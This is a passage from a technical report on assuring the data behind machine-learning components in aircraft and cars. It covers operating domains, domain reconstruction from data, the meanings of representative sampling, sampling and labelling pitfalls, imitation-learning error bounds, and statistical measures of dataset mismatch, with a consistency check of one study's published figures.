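| Inlier | A faulty record that looks normal because of a processing error | A record from 20,000 feet that a scaling error turned into 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside the domain as written, but outside it once engineers add a missing parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

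The same data point can belong to different categories at different levels. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is out-of-domain for the network but a corner case for the component containing it. Other software in the component must therefore recognise this input and keep it from the network. If an input is also outside the component's domain, the surrounding system must handle it.

The example also contains two mistakes in the domain itself. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or the limit is too low. A runtime monitor can reveal this mistake because speed is one of the listed parameters. The omission of air temperature from the list is more troublesome. The same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number in warmer air, so the network may receive a pair of inputs that looks normal and give an output suited to different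 conditions. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect such inputs. At best, it might detect a consequence, such as an output outside the plausible range.

### Definition by experts

Experts usually define the operating domain before anyone collects data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* sets out a procedure for doing so under European guidance. Engineers first describe how people will use the system, including situations outside its intended conditions. They then work through the surroundings layer by layer, from fixed structures to weather and other traffic, and record in a table each attribute's range and whether the domain includes it. For the learned component, they add each attribute's expected distribution and the sensor that measures it. Independent specialists review the result for correctness and completeness.

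This method needs people who understand both the operation and the sensors, and its main weakness is that they may overlook attributes that matter. Under the table's rules, engineers assume that any attribute not listed has no effect, and they must validate that assumption later. The reflective surfaces that made Ivanov and colleagues' racing car crash were such an attribute. Engineers might have found them with one of the procedure's techniques, in which they trace the signal's path and list everything that can affect it. Following a laser beam to a wall and back would give them reason to consider the wall's material.

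The attributes of an operating domain need realistic values. The procedure produced 16 attributes for VCAS, including the pilot's response time and satellite positioning error, but the worked example sets both to zero. Earlier research had also assumed an immediate response, whereas Pai allows a taxiing pilot three seconds. A domain that contains only instant responses cannot show how well the advisories work for a pilot who hesitates.

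Experts also find it harder to supply frequencies than ranges. In the VCAS table, the distribution column has entries only for attributes with a constant value. The developers must collect data before they can fill in the rest.

### Reconstruction from data

For complex processes such as weather, experts may know the range of each parameter but not which combinations occur. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reconstruct the domain from recorded conditions instead. Their method treats each recorded condition xᵢ as a point and surrounds it with a kernel, a smooth function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance:

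αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

The matrix Σᵢ sets the width of the kernel along each parameter. Points with close neighbours get wide kernels that bridge the gaps between them, while isolated points get narrow ones. The method then combines all N kernels into a single score, called the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

A condition where two kernels each have a value of 0.5 has an affinity of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A condition belongs to the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using valid recordings that they kept aside, so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of future valid conditions. If they also have examples of conditions that must stay outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearby kernels until each example's affinity is low enough.

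The kernels can follow the shape of the data much more closely than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. When Christensen and colleagues tested both on conditions deliberately excluded from the VCAS domain, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% and the kernels 4.2%. The kernels' error fell to 0.55% when the researchers supplied examples from the excluded region.

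The researchers also built domains from 622,110 recorded states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS, its counterpart for turns, and tested them against the known parameter ranges. More than 99% of the test points that the kernels accepted were inside the domain. However, the kernels accepted only 59% of the valid test points for VCAS and 46% for HCAS, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. The threshold was meant to exclude only 10% of new valid conditions from the same source as the recordings, but half of the test points came from across the permitted ranges and slightly beyond.

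The reconstructed domain can also depend heavily on the kernel widths. Christensen and colleagues ran a synthetic test with sparse data and five parameters, far fewer than a road scene has. They measured overlap as the area common to the true and reconstructed domains, divided by the area that either covers. At a fixed threshold, the overlap was at most 3% with the default rule for setting the widths, but up to 59% with narrower kernels. Calibrating the threshold controls how many valid conditions the method excludes, but it does not remove this sensitivity to the widths.

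A more fundamental limitation is that the method finds where data are dense, which is different from where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that the domain keeps any unsafe conditions that were recorded and omits valid ones that were not. They did not test the effect of distribution shift or mislabelled recordings. The kernels also use only recorded parameters, so the method, like the experts, misses air temperature if nobody recorded it.

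Deriving the domain from data also becomes circular if engineers then use that domain to judge the same data. Suppose a manufacturer records a million kilometres of driving without snow. The domain derived from these recordings contains no snow, and the recordings cover it almost perfectly. The manufacturer then reports a complete dataset, based on a check that could hardly have failed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* warns against generating a domain from an available dataset for the related reason that the dataset may not fully represent the operating environment. Yet its own plan to fill in the distribution column from collected data can bring back the circularity, because comparing a dataset with frequencies taken from that same dataset can't show whether it represents the operating environment.

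A reconstructed domain still shows where evidence exists, which makes it useful. A runtime monitor could use it to warn that the machine has entered unfamiliar conditions, and experts could ask whether the machine will operate in conditions the domain does not cover. Christensen and colleagues likewise present the reconstructed domain as support for expert definitions and as one piece of evidence in a safety case.

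### An ontology with probabilities

Measured accuracy depends on the mix of conditions in the test, as the earlier example of low sun showed. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. For the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, accuracy is 90.7%. If the operating domain lists cats and dogs without their frequencies, we cannot use it to determine which tester is right.

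Wiesbrock starts with an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur, their properties and the relations between them. It divides all possible situations into classes, such as a curved regional railway line in heavy rain, and each class receives a probability. Because there are too many combinations to enter every probability by hand, engineers specify how often each property occurs on its own and state the important dependencies separately. An algorithm then calculates a joint distribution that preserves the individual frequencies and follows the stated dependencies as closely as possible.

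Suppose 70% of days are warm and 5% have snow. If warmth and snow were independent, 3.5% of generated test cases would show snow on a warm day. Given the rule that snow never falls on warm days, the algorithm assigns all the snow to cold days, so one cold day in six has snow. Wiesbrock also allows looser dependencies, such as a temperature that rises towards midday, with a setting for how much it varies around that pattern.

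This method needs reliable frequencies and a complete list of dependencies. If low sun and a wet road are each present in 10% of driving, they could coincide in anywhere from 0% to 10% of it, but the model treats them as independent and gives 1% unless someone states a dependency. Omitting a dependency can therefore distort the test as much as omitting a parameter. In this example, the test could underrepresent low sun glaring off a wet road, which might blind a camera in every frame.

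The classes may also be too coarse. Wiesbrock recommends dividing them until the system is likely to fail equally often throughout each class, but he admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. In the braking example, they would have to separate pedestrians in dark coats against dark hedges from other pedestrians at dusk before knowing that this combination causes failures. Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the real frequencies is better than none. That is reasonable for estimating average accuracy, but whether a system meets a requirement of 1 miss in 100,000 encounters can depend entirely on a rare class that the ontology leaves out.

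Once the probabilities are written down, engineers can check them against sources other than the development data. Wiesbrock, for example, takes wind and rainfall from meteorological records. He also suggests reconstructing a probabilistic ontology from labelled training data. This makes the contents of a dataset readable, but using the ontology to judge the same dataset would be circular. For the braking system, the manufacturer could estimate low sun from weather records and the times at which people drive, and pedestrian encounters from independent traffic observations. If the recordings contain half as much low sun as estimated, the engineers have found either a gap in the data or a mistake in the domain.

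## Collecting data and knowing how they were generated

Once engineers have written down the operating domain, they need recordings from it, such as camera images, laser scans or the commands of a human driver. How they obtain these recordings limits what they can conclude from them. Two sets of 100,000 street images may look alike even if one comes from randomly chosen journeys and the other from cars that saved images only when the driver braked hard. Engineers can use only the first set to estimate how often a detector misses pedestrians in ordinary driving, because most of the pedestrians in the second set are people a driver had already noticed.

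The data-generating process is everything that determines which data arise and how often: the world, the sensors, the collection method, the labelling and the system's own actions. Assessors need a description of this process because they can rarely work it out from the finished files. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study for the European aviation regulator EASA, found that none of the dataset tests it tried could isolate the factors that affect whether data are representative or complete.

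### Four meanings of "representative"

Safety guidance often calls for representative data without making clear what that means. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Sufficiency of training data*, for example, calls for data "sufficiently representative" of the operating environment and then for "sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios", although a dataset can easily have one of these properties without the other.

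Statisticians have disagreed about the word "representative" since 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed that a sample could stand in for a census. Chasalow and Levy (2021) recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that Kiær wanted an "approximate miniature" of the population. They point out that no sample can match the population in every respect, because it would also have to match on every combination of variables. For example, a dataset with the right share of night scenes and the right share of children may contain no children at night.

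*Representative sampling* (Kruskal and Mosteller, 1979) catalogued the uses of the term, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applied that catalogue to machine learning. Four of the meanings matter most here.

| Meaning | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miniature | Every condition has the same share as in operation | One encounter in ten has low sun, as on the road |
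| Random sample | Nothing in the selection favours particular cases | Encounters drawn by lot from all journeys |
| Coverage | Every relevant condition occurs, in any proportion | As many encounters with low sun as without |
| Adequacy for a purpose | The data can answer one particular question | One clip of a missed child refutes the claim that the detector never misses children |

Randomness is a property of the procedure that produced a dataset, so a random sample may not be a miniature of the population. The course text *Statistics and language* gives the example of five random draws from a symmetric distribution. On average, all five land above the mean once in 32 attempts, giving a poor miniature even though the procedure was sound. Neyman (1934) compared random sampling with purposive selection, in which surveyors choose units so that known averages match the population, and used "representative"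 to describe the method instead of the sample.

Neyman's usage suits learned components because engineers can examine a procedure even though they cannot know the true distribution of inputs in operation. Chasalow and Levy also quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who argued that only random selection justifies assuming that a sample that matches on tested variables also matches on untested ones. A team can match its recordings to road conditions on weather and time of day, but the recordings may still differ from those conditions on a variable nobody thought of, such as the reflectivity of walls.

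Machine learning researchers who call data "representative" mostly mean coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 108 papers that introduced datasets at a major conference in 2021. Of these, 66 used the word to mean coverage and 15 to mean a miniature of the population, while ten asserted that their data were representative without explanation. An engineer who adopts a published "representative" dataset probably gets varied data, which are useful for training but do not by themselves support an estimate of the failure rate. It helps to reserve "representativeness" for agreement with the distribution in operation, or with the one prescribed for the domain, and to call coverage "completeness".

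### Sampling for training and sampling for estimation

In *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) discuss data for railways, aircraft and cars. Test data must contain each condition in the proportion expected in operation if they are used to estimate performance there. Training data can have different proportions, such as far more landings and take-offs than their share of an aircraft's flying time.

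Over-sampling rare dangerous situations helps training because the algorithm minimises average error, which these situations would otherwise barely affect. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, explain this in terms of risk, which safety engineers often define as frequency multiplied by severity. A standard training objective reflects only frequency. Developers can add severity by giving severe errors more weight or by including more examples of severe cases.

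This can make the network worse at common cases, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard showed with linear models trained on US census data to predict the incomes of Californian workers. One model used all 156,532 records. Another used a fifth of them, in the population's proportions of age, sex and race. The third used the same number as the second but favoured unusual records. The proportional sample gave almost the same mean squared error as the full data, 0.7915 against 0.7912. Favouring unusual records raised the error to 0.8321, but a measure of how far predictions differed between White and Native American workers with the same income fell from 0.0017 to 0.0010. Native Americans made up 0.9% of the records. A different method of increasing variety raised the error by only 1%, but hardly reduced the disparity. These were simple models of tabular data, and a large neural network may have enough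 capacity to learn rare cases while losing less accuracy on common ones.

Engineers can also estimate a failure rate from test data that deliberately over-represent some conditions, if they know how the proportions differ from those in operation. The earlier detector misses 40% of pedestrians in low sun and 7% otherwise. Low sun occurs in one encounter in ten, so the overall miss rate is 10.3%. A test with 500 encounters of each kind would give a raw miss rate of 23.5%, but weighting the two rates by 0.1 and 0.9 recovers 10.3%.

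If the encounters are independent, the balanced test reduces the standard error for low sun from 4.9 to 2.2 percentage points compared with a proportional test of 1,000 encounters, while the standard error of the overall rate rises only from 0.91 to 1.05 points. Over-sampling is therefore sensible when the requirement sets a separate limit for low sun. However, the calculation requires a reliable figure for how often low sun occurs in operation, and weighting cannot account for cases that had no chance of entering the dataset.

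### From the street to the test set

Recordings pass through several stages before they become a test set, and each stage can change what they represent. The examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

Recorded data contain only what was present at the place and time of recording. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets because nobody foresaw them. A detector trained on such data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. A planner that uses walking speed to predict the rider's position two seconds later could then be badly wrong.

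The sensor and its mounting affect every image. If a manufacturer records training images with a camera behind the windscreen and then sells a model with the camera in the grille, pedestrians appear from a lower angle and against a different background. Cappi and colleagues recommend listing every difference between the training and production recording chains, including resolution, frame rate and compression, and estimating its effect. Developers can reduce a sharp image to the resolution of the production camera, but they cannot recover detail that a poorer camera never captured. Tests of the complete system should use data from the production chain.

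Storing everything a large fleet records is rarely practical, so each car keeps only the moments that meet a recording trigger. Suppose the cars save a clip only when their detector reports a pedestrian. Any pedestrian it misses completely leaves no clip, so the saved data make the detector look almost perfect. A new detector trained on these clips may miss the same kinds of pedestrians. Saving clips at random times as well can reduce this problem.

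Filtering can then remove the most informative images. Cappi and colleagues recommend cleaning outliers from datasets, but they define an outlier as something irrelevant to operation. A frame blurred by rain on the lens does not fit that definition, though it is unpleasant to label, because the car's camera will produce many like it. A script that deletes blurred frames therefore makes the test easier than the conditions the car will meet on the road.

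Labelling errors are especially harmful when the same images are difficult for both annotators and detectors. Suppose annotators overlook 2% of pedestrians, mostly people half hidden by parked vans, and the detector misses all of these and 7% of the others. The measured miss rate is 7%, but the true rate is 8.9%. According to Cappi and colleagues, developers commonly check labels only where the model performed worst. That check would never find these errors, because the detector's output matches the incorrect label. Cappi and colleagues recommend having experts check a representative subset instead, and assigning images to annotators in random order, because a long run of similar images can bias a person's judgement.

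Information can leak between training and test sets even when they share no images. SMIRK's developers therefore kept each simulated person in one set, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that recordings from the same part of a city can cause the same problem. The Cityscapes driving dataset avoids it by placing each city in only one set. If developers enlarge a dataset with altered copies of images, each copy must stay in the same set as its original. Information also leaks when a team evaluates several models on the same test set and keeps the best, since its score may partly reflect peculiarities of those images. Cappi and colleagues therefore advise keeping the test set secret from the training team until the model is final.

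### How many samples are in one drive?

A camera can record thousands of frames in a few minutes, but consecutive frames mostly repeat each other. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from each household. Let n be the number of frames, m the number per encounter, and ρ the correlation between the detector's errors on two frames of the same encounter. The number of independent frames that would give an equally precise miss rate is

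n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 100 encounters have 20 frames each, and frames from the same encounter have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 frames give about as much information as 190 independent ones. At a miss rate of 7%, the standard error is then 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if all the frames were independent. Doubling the camera's frame rate would barely reduce this error, because it adds frames but no new encounters.

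Even this calculation overstates the evidence if all 100 encounters come from one drive, because they share the same weather, town, camera and dirt on the lens. The whole drive counts as a single sample when measuring how weather affects the detector. Developers should therefore report the number of drives and encounters alongside the number of frames, and record more drives when they need more evidence.

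Keeping one frame per encounter would remove much of the dependence, but engineers need the whole sequence to check a requirement on whole encounters. They can instead count each encounter as one success or failure.

### When the controller creates its own data

A learned controller's decisions affect the data it later receives, a difficulty that much of the guidance on data leaves out. Abrecht and colleagues limit their analysis to perception without a feedback loop. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, likewise focus on data collected independently of the model's decisions, as a reasonable first step towards certification.

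Suppose developers train a network to steer by copying an expert driver, a method called behaviour cloning. The expert stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from its edge. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge, where the network has little training data and is likely to make another error. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), one mistake can lead to observations completely unlike those in the expert's demonstrations.

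An earlier argument by Ross and Bagnell, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates, puts a limit on the damage. Consider a task of H steps in which each step can cost at most 1, and an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. In the states that the expert visits, the network chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step. Until its first mistake, it is in exactly those states, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case, the network then loses that step and all the remaining ones, H − t + 1 in total. Adding up the possibilities gives

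expected loss ≤ Σ ε(H − t + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2 ≤ εH², summed from t = 1 to H.

The loss also cannot exceed H, because there are only H steps to lose. With an error probability of 1 in 1,000, the sum limits the loss to about 5 steps in a 100-step task and about 500 in a 1,000-step task. At ten decisions a second, those tasks last 10 and 100 seconds. If the car could return to the expert's path immediately after each mistake, the expected losses would be 0.1 steps and 1 step.

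Most cars would fall between these extremes, since a network that still recognises the lane after drifting ten centimetres can steer back. The error rate on the expert's data does not measure how well the network recovers. More demonstrations reduce that error rate, but long tasks need a great many. For a task with |S| possible states and N demonstrations, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* derives an error probability of roughly |S|/N, which makes the bound on the loss proportional to |S|H²/N. A task twice as long then needs four times as many demonstrations for the same bound.

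Developers can instead collect data while the learned controller is operating. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) summarises the best-known method, DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced. Developers run a mixture of the expert and the current network and record the states it visits. The expert then gives the correct action for each state. Developers add these examples to all the earlier data, retrain the network and repeat. Over time, the training set comes to include the situations that the network's mistakes produce and the actions that correct them. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

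DAgger cannot help if recovery is impossible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, querying the expert during training gives no improvement over behaviour cloning. DAgger is also harder to use on a real machine than in a game, where a crash does no harm. A safety driver who takes over early prevents accidents but ends the recording before the car reaches the states that matter most. Developers can let the network fail in a simulator instead, but the simulator's errors then become part of the data.

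Data collected in this way are still training data and do not represent the final controller's operation, because they mix states visited by several earlier networks and the expert. To estimate the final controller's failure rate, engineers have to freeze it and record new runs. If they retrain it afterwards, the new version may visit different states, so they need another set of runs.

The same feedback can affect a pedestrian detector, even though it doesn't steer the car. Human drivers usually slow down well before they reach a pedestrian, so recordings of their driving contain few images of someone 15 metres ahead of a car at 70 km/h. An emergency braking system that reacts late will produce this view. Its developers must collect such images deliberately, probably with mannequins on a test track or in simulation.

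### Synthetic images and pretrained models

Developers can use a simulator to produce any number of images of a rare case. They can also change one attribute at a time, such as the colour of a coat, and measure its effect on the detector, which is almost impossible on a public road.

A large number of images does not guarantee much variety. SMIRK's simulated images, for example, show only eight people. Adding 5,000 rendered images of three wheelchair models would correct a numerical shortage of wheelchair users but would not show how much real users, wheelchairs and lighting vary. Abrecht and colleagues suggest recording on real roads, rather than on test tracks or in simulators, to capture details that no domain description can specify, such as worn paint or an unusual reflection.

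Synthetic images may also differ from camera images in ways that people hardly notice but a network can learn to rely on. Developers can check whether the synthetic images help by training the detector with and without them, then testing both versions on camera images of wheelchair users who appear in neither training set. If the final test also uses synthetic images, its result applies only to the simulator.

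Pretrained foundation models create a different problem, because the company that builds the model into a machine (the integrator) may have no access to the original training data. Grover and colleagues describe models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, which turn camera images and a written command into robot movements. Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device is a model of this kind that runs entirely on the robot and controls two-handed manipulation.

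An integrator usually adapts such a model with its own recordings, which it can document in full. If the supplier does not disclose the rest of the training data, the integrator cannot meet two of the recommendations by Cappi and colleagues: that developers can trace the training data to the operating domain and restore any data used in training. It also cannot tell whether a failure in low sun comes from a lack of examples or some other weakness.

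Undisclosed training data also weaken testing, because the model may have been trained on the public driving dataset used to test it, and a high score could then partly reflect memorisation. The integrator can largely avoid this by testing on unpublished recordings made after the supplier finished the model. It also needs to keep the model at one version, since an update from the supplier creates a new component with an equally unknown training history.

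### The data record

An assessor needs a record of each stage of the data's history. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend stating the purpose of the data, the target population, the intended meaning of "representative" and the sampling method. Cappi and colleagues add the technical history, including the source of each item and every later change. For a car, a record that follows their advice and addresses the problems described above would contain at least the following:

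| Part of the process | What to record | What an assessor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The operating domain, the use of each dataset and the claimed type of representativeness | Whether developers estimated a failure rate from data meant for training |
| Place and time | Route, date, hour and weather of every drive | Which conditions have few or no recordings |
| Sensor | Model, mounting, settings, software version and compression | How the recording chain differs from the production car |
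| Selection | Trigger rules and the probability of selecting each kind of case | Whether weighting is possible, and which cases could never enter |
| Filtering | The rule, the number of deleted items and a sample of them | Whether difficult but valid cases disappeared |
| Labels | Instructions, the annotator of each label and the results of independent checks | Whether errors cluster by annotator or condition |
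| Split | The drive, place and people in each item, and the number of evaluations on the test set | Whether information leaked from the test set |
| Control | The driver or controller version during each recording | Whether the states match those that the current controller visits |
| Outside material | Simulator version, pretrained model version and what the supplier disclosed | Which parts of the history nobody can check |

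Such a record would have helped Kidd and Spivey, who could not tell why two of the three cars in their 2025 night-time trials never slowed for a mannequin with reflective strips. They could at least have checked whether the developers' data included people in reflective clothing and whether a filter had removed overexposed images.

Developers can leave things out of a record, or write down a procedure they did not follow. An assessor can check this by choosing a few test images at random and asking the developers to trace each one to its original recording and show the rule that selected it, who labelled it and every change made since.

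## Testing whether a dataset is representative and complete

An assessor can use a record of how data were generated to identify which problems to expect. Engineers then compare the dataset with the operating domain to find out whether those problems occurred. If they can describe the domain with measurable parameters, such as rainfall or the distance to another aircraft, they choose a target distribution for each parameter, which gives the share of records that each value should have. To test representativeness, they divide the parameter's range into bins, count the records in each bin, and calculate how far the counts depart from the target. To test completeness, they check which combinations of bins, such as heavy rain at night, contain any records.

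### What European guidance asks for

In European aviation, the main requirements come from EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), which sets objectives and suggests an "anticipated means of compliance" for many of them. Objective DA-04 requires developers to specify the data quality they need, including completeness, representativeness and independence between the training, validation and test sets. DM-07 requires them to verify the data against those requirements. DM-08 requires a later check that, among other things, the test set covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".

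DM-07-2, the means of compliance for representativeness, defines a representative dataset as one sampled independently from the input space according to the right distribution. For simple parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, it suggests standard statistical tests, including chi-squared. Developers should set the requirements for choosing a test before they see the results, because someone who picks a test afterwards can justify almost any dataset. For completeness, DM-07-1 suggests dividing the input space into small boxes (hypercubes) and counting the data points in each.

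None of these passages sets a numerical threshold, so developers have to decide how fine the bins should be, how many points a box needs and how large a mismatch is tolerable. EASA has since proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

The MLEAP project, which produced the study *Machine Learning Application Approval* for EASA, looked for practical ways to assess completeness and representativeness. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence them and tried methods on images, recorded speech and tables from ACAS Xu. The speech experiments gave no useful results. The other methods gave information that the study calls "fuzzy", which experts had to interpret, and no method was sufficient alone.

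EASA (2024) also noted a lack of tools designed for these tasks and called the balance between representativeness and diversity delicate. For example, one of its suggestions for completeness is to project the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot, check that the points fill it evenly, and thin out any dense clusters. But common conditions form dense clusters in a representative dataset, so thinning them out makes the data less representative.

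### Measuring a mismatch

Suppose low sun occurs in 10% of encounters on the road, as in the earlier braking example, but in only 5% of the recorded ones. Let pᵢ be the target share of bin i, qᵢ its share in the data, k the number of bins and n the number of records. The chi-squared statistic is

χ² = n · Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ.

If the records are independent draws from the target, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Engineers usually reject the match if χ² exceeds a threshold that such draws would exceed only 5% of the time. For two bins, low sun and everything else, that threshold is 3.84. The approximation needs at least about five expected records in every bin, so finer bins require more data.

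The statistic grows in proportion to n, so a small dataset can pass despite a serious mismatch, and a very large one can fail because of a trivial mismatch. With 100 encounters, the halved share of low sun gives χ² = 2.8, and the dataset passes. With a million encounters, a share of 9.9% instead of 10% gives χ² = 11.1, and the dataset fails.

Cramér's V removes this dependence on the number of records:

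V = √(χ² / n).

For the halved share of low sun, V is 0.17 whatever the size of the dataset. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the mismatch in another way:

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

D is zero when all the shares agree, and it rises steeply when the data contain very little of something the target includes. An empty bin would make D infinite, so engineers replace the bin's zero share with a tiny one, such as one in a million. When the share of low sun is halved, D is 0.021.

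The two measures are closely related when the mismatch is small. If qᵢ = pᵢ(1 + dᵢ), then ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = −ln(1 + dᵢ), which is about −dᵢ + dᵢ²/2. The terms pᵢdᵢ add up to zero because both sets of shares add up to 1. This leaves

D ≈ ½ Σ pᵢdᵢ² = V²/2.

Neither measure accounts for the order of the bins, so moving a tenth of the records to the next altitude bin can change the result as much as moving them to the opposite end of the range.

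### From a pass or fail to a graded result

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the regulator's work with Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer. The two organisations investigated formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties, as a way to assure machine learning. Their example was a network that predicts how much useful life a piece of equipment has left.

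*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project team compared the durations of individual flight phases with the normal distributions prescribed in the ODD, mainly using the chi-squared test. The team found that the test could reject data that looked like a good match on a plot. Choosing a different significance level could change the result, but the team would have had to justify that choice. Small or empty bins and limited data also made the test less reliable.

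Stefani and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, had the opposite problem of too much data. In their study, published in August 2026, they replaced the pass or fail verdict with ratings based on D and V:

| Rating | Divergence D | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
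| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

They present these limits as engineering guidance rather than regulation. The limits for V follow conventions from a statistics textbook for the behavioural sciences, so they don't reflect the consequences of a mismatch in an aircraft or a car. A dataset with the share of low sun halved is still rated "Excellent" on D and "Good" on V, although the measured miss rate would be 8.65% instead of the true 10.3%.

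The two scales also conflict. For small mismatches, D = 0.05 corresponds to V = 0.32, so a dataset just inside "Excellent" on one scale is "Poor" on the other.

More seriously, D and V can fail to show that a rare condition is missing from the dataset. In the earlier braking example, a condition that hides the pedestrian in 1 encounter in 1,000 accounted for almost all the missed encounters. If the dataset omits this condition, D is 0.006 and V is 0.03, both rated "Excellent". Stefani and colleagues require at least one record in every bin before they consider D or V. This prevents the omission only if the rare condition has its own bin, and even then a single record satisfies the rule.

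### A collision-avoidance dataset, one parameter at a time

Stefani and colleagues applied the method to 1.97 million rows of data from simulated encounters between two aircraft. Each encounter began about 55 seconds before the closest point of approach. About 30 seconds before that point, the aircraft automatically carried out the manoeuvre advised by HCAS or VCAS. The data came from earlier experiments run for other purposes, so the study demonstrates the method but is not a fair test of the dataset.

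Their procedure for choosing a target starts with representative data from real operations. If none exist, engineers fall back on a reference simulation, then a physical argument, and finally expert judgement or an existing standard. They record the source of each target and mark a parameter as undefined if they find no source for it. In this study, the targets came from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. For example, the time to closest approach counts down steadily, so regular sampling should give a uniform distribution. For the aircraft's vertical rate, the researchers assumed a normal distribution because extreme climbs and descents are rare in ordinary flight.

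With every number of bins the researchers tried, the chi-squared test rejected every parameter, including VCAS's time to closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform. They attribute this to the size of the dataset and conclude that the test is unsuitable here. The test also assumes independent draws, but successive rows are not independent because they come from the same simulated flight.

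Data can fill most of the bins and still differ too much from the target distribution, as happened with the altitude difference between the two aircraft. The data spanned 92.96% of the permitted range of −2,800 to 2,800 feet and filled 89.65% of the bins, but its divergence from the target was 1.0382, a "Fail". Most records lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the normal distribution chosen as the target spread broadly across the range.

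That result could mean that either the data or the target is wrong. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate at small altitude differences, so their broad target is partly responsible. The vertical rate also failed, with a divergence of 1.5507. Its target describes ordinary flight, but the simulated aircraft were making the avoidance climbs and descents that VCAS had advised. An assessor who saw only "Fail" might ask for more data when the team first needs a better target.

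The comparison also leaves out records outside the ODD. VCAS's times to closest approach matched well within the permitted range, but they spanned 375% of that range, and many came from after the aircraft had passed each other.

### Do the printed values agree with each other?

The study's figures can be checked against the relation D ≈ V²/2. The check and the explanation that follows are inferences from the published numbers; Stefani and colleagues do not report an error.

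For HCAS's time to closest approach, the printed V is 0.0060, so D should be about 0.000018. The printed D is 0.0019, about 105 times as large. HCAS's distance to the intruder has the same discrepancy, with V = 0.0212 and D = 0.0236. Both parameters have 100 bins, and the numbers would nearly agree if the researchers' software had divided χ² by 99 (the number of bins minus one) as well as by the number of records to calculate V. The paper's formula for V doesn't include the division by 99, but its discussion describes V as normalised by both sample size and degrees of freedom, which would include it.

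If this explanation is right, the paper's formula gives a V about ten times (√99) the printed value for parameters with 100 bins. The rating for altitude then changes from "Good" to "Fail".

| Parameter | Divergence D | V as printed | V if rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS altitude difference | 1.0382, Fail | 0.1682, Good | 1.67, Fail |
| VCAS own vertical rate | 1.5507, Fail | 0.2357, Moderate | 2.35, Fail |
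| VCAS time to closest approach | 0.0002, Excellent | 0.0013, Excellent | 0.013, Excellent |
| HCAS distance to intruder | 0.0236, Excellent | 0.0212, Excellent | 0.21, Moderate |
| HCAS bearing | 1.1164, Fail | 0.2782, Moderate | 2.77, Fail |
| HCAS relative heading | 1.1599, Fail | 0.5563, Fail | 5.54, Fail |
| HCAS intruder speed (20 bins) | 0.0444, Excellent | 0.0202, Excellent | 0.09, Excellent |
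| HCAS time to closest approach | 0.0019, Excellent | 0.0060, Excellent | 0.06, Excellent |

Two other results support the same conclusion. Under the paper's formula, the share of data in any altitude band can differ from its target share by at most V/2. The printed V would limit that difference to 8.4 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with data bunched around zero and a target spread over thousands of feet. For VCAS's time to closest approach, the printed V implies that χ² is at most about 3.3, even if the calculation includes all 1.97 million rows. With 100 bins, the test rejects a match only when χ² exceeds about 123, yet the researchers report a rejection.

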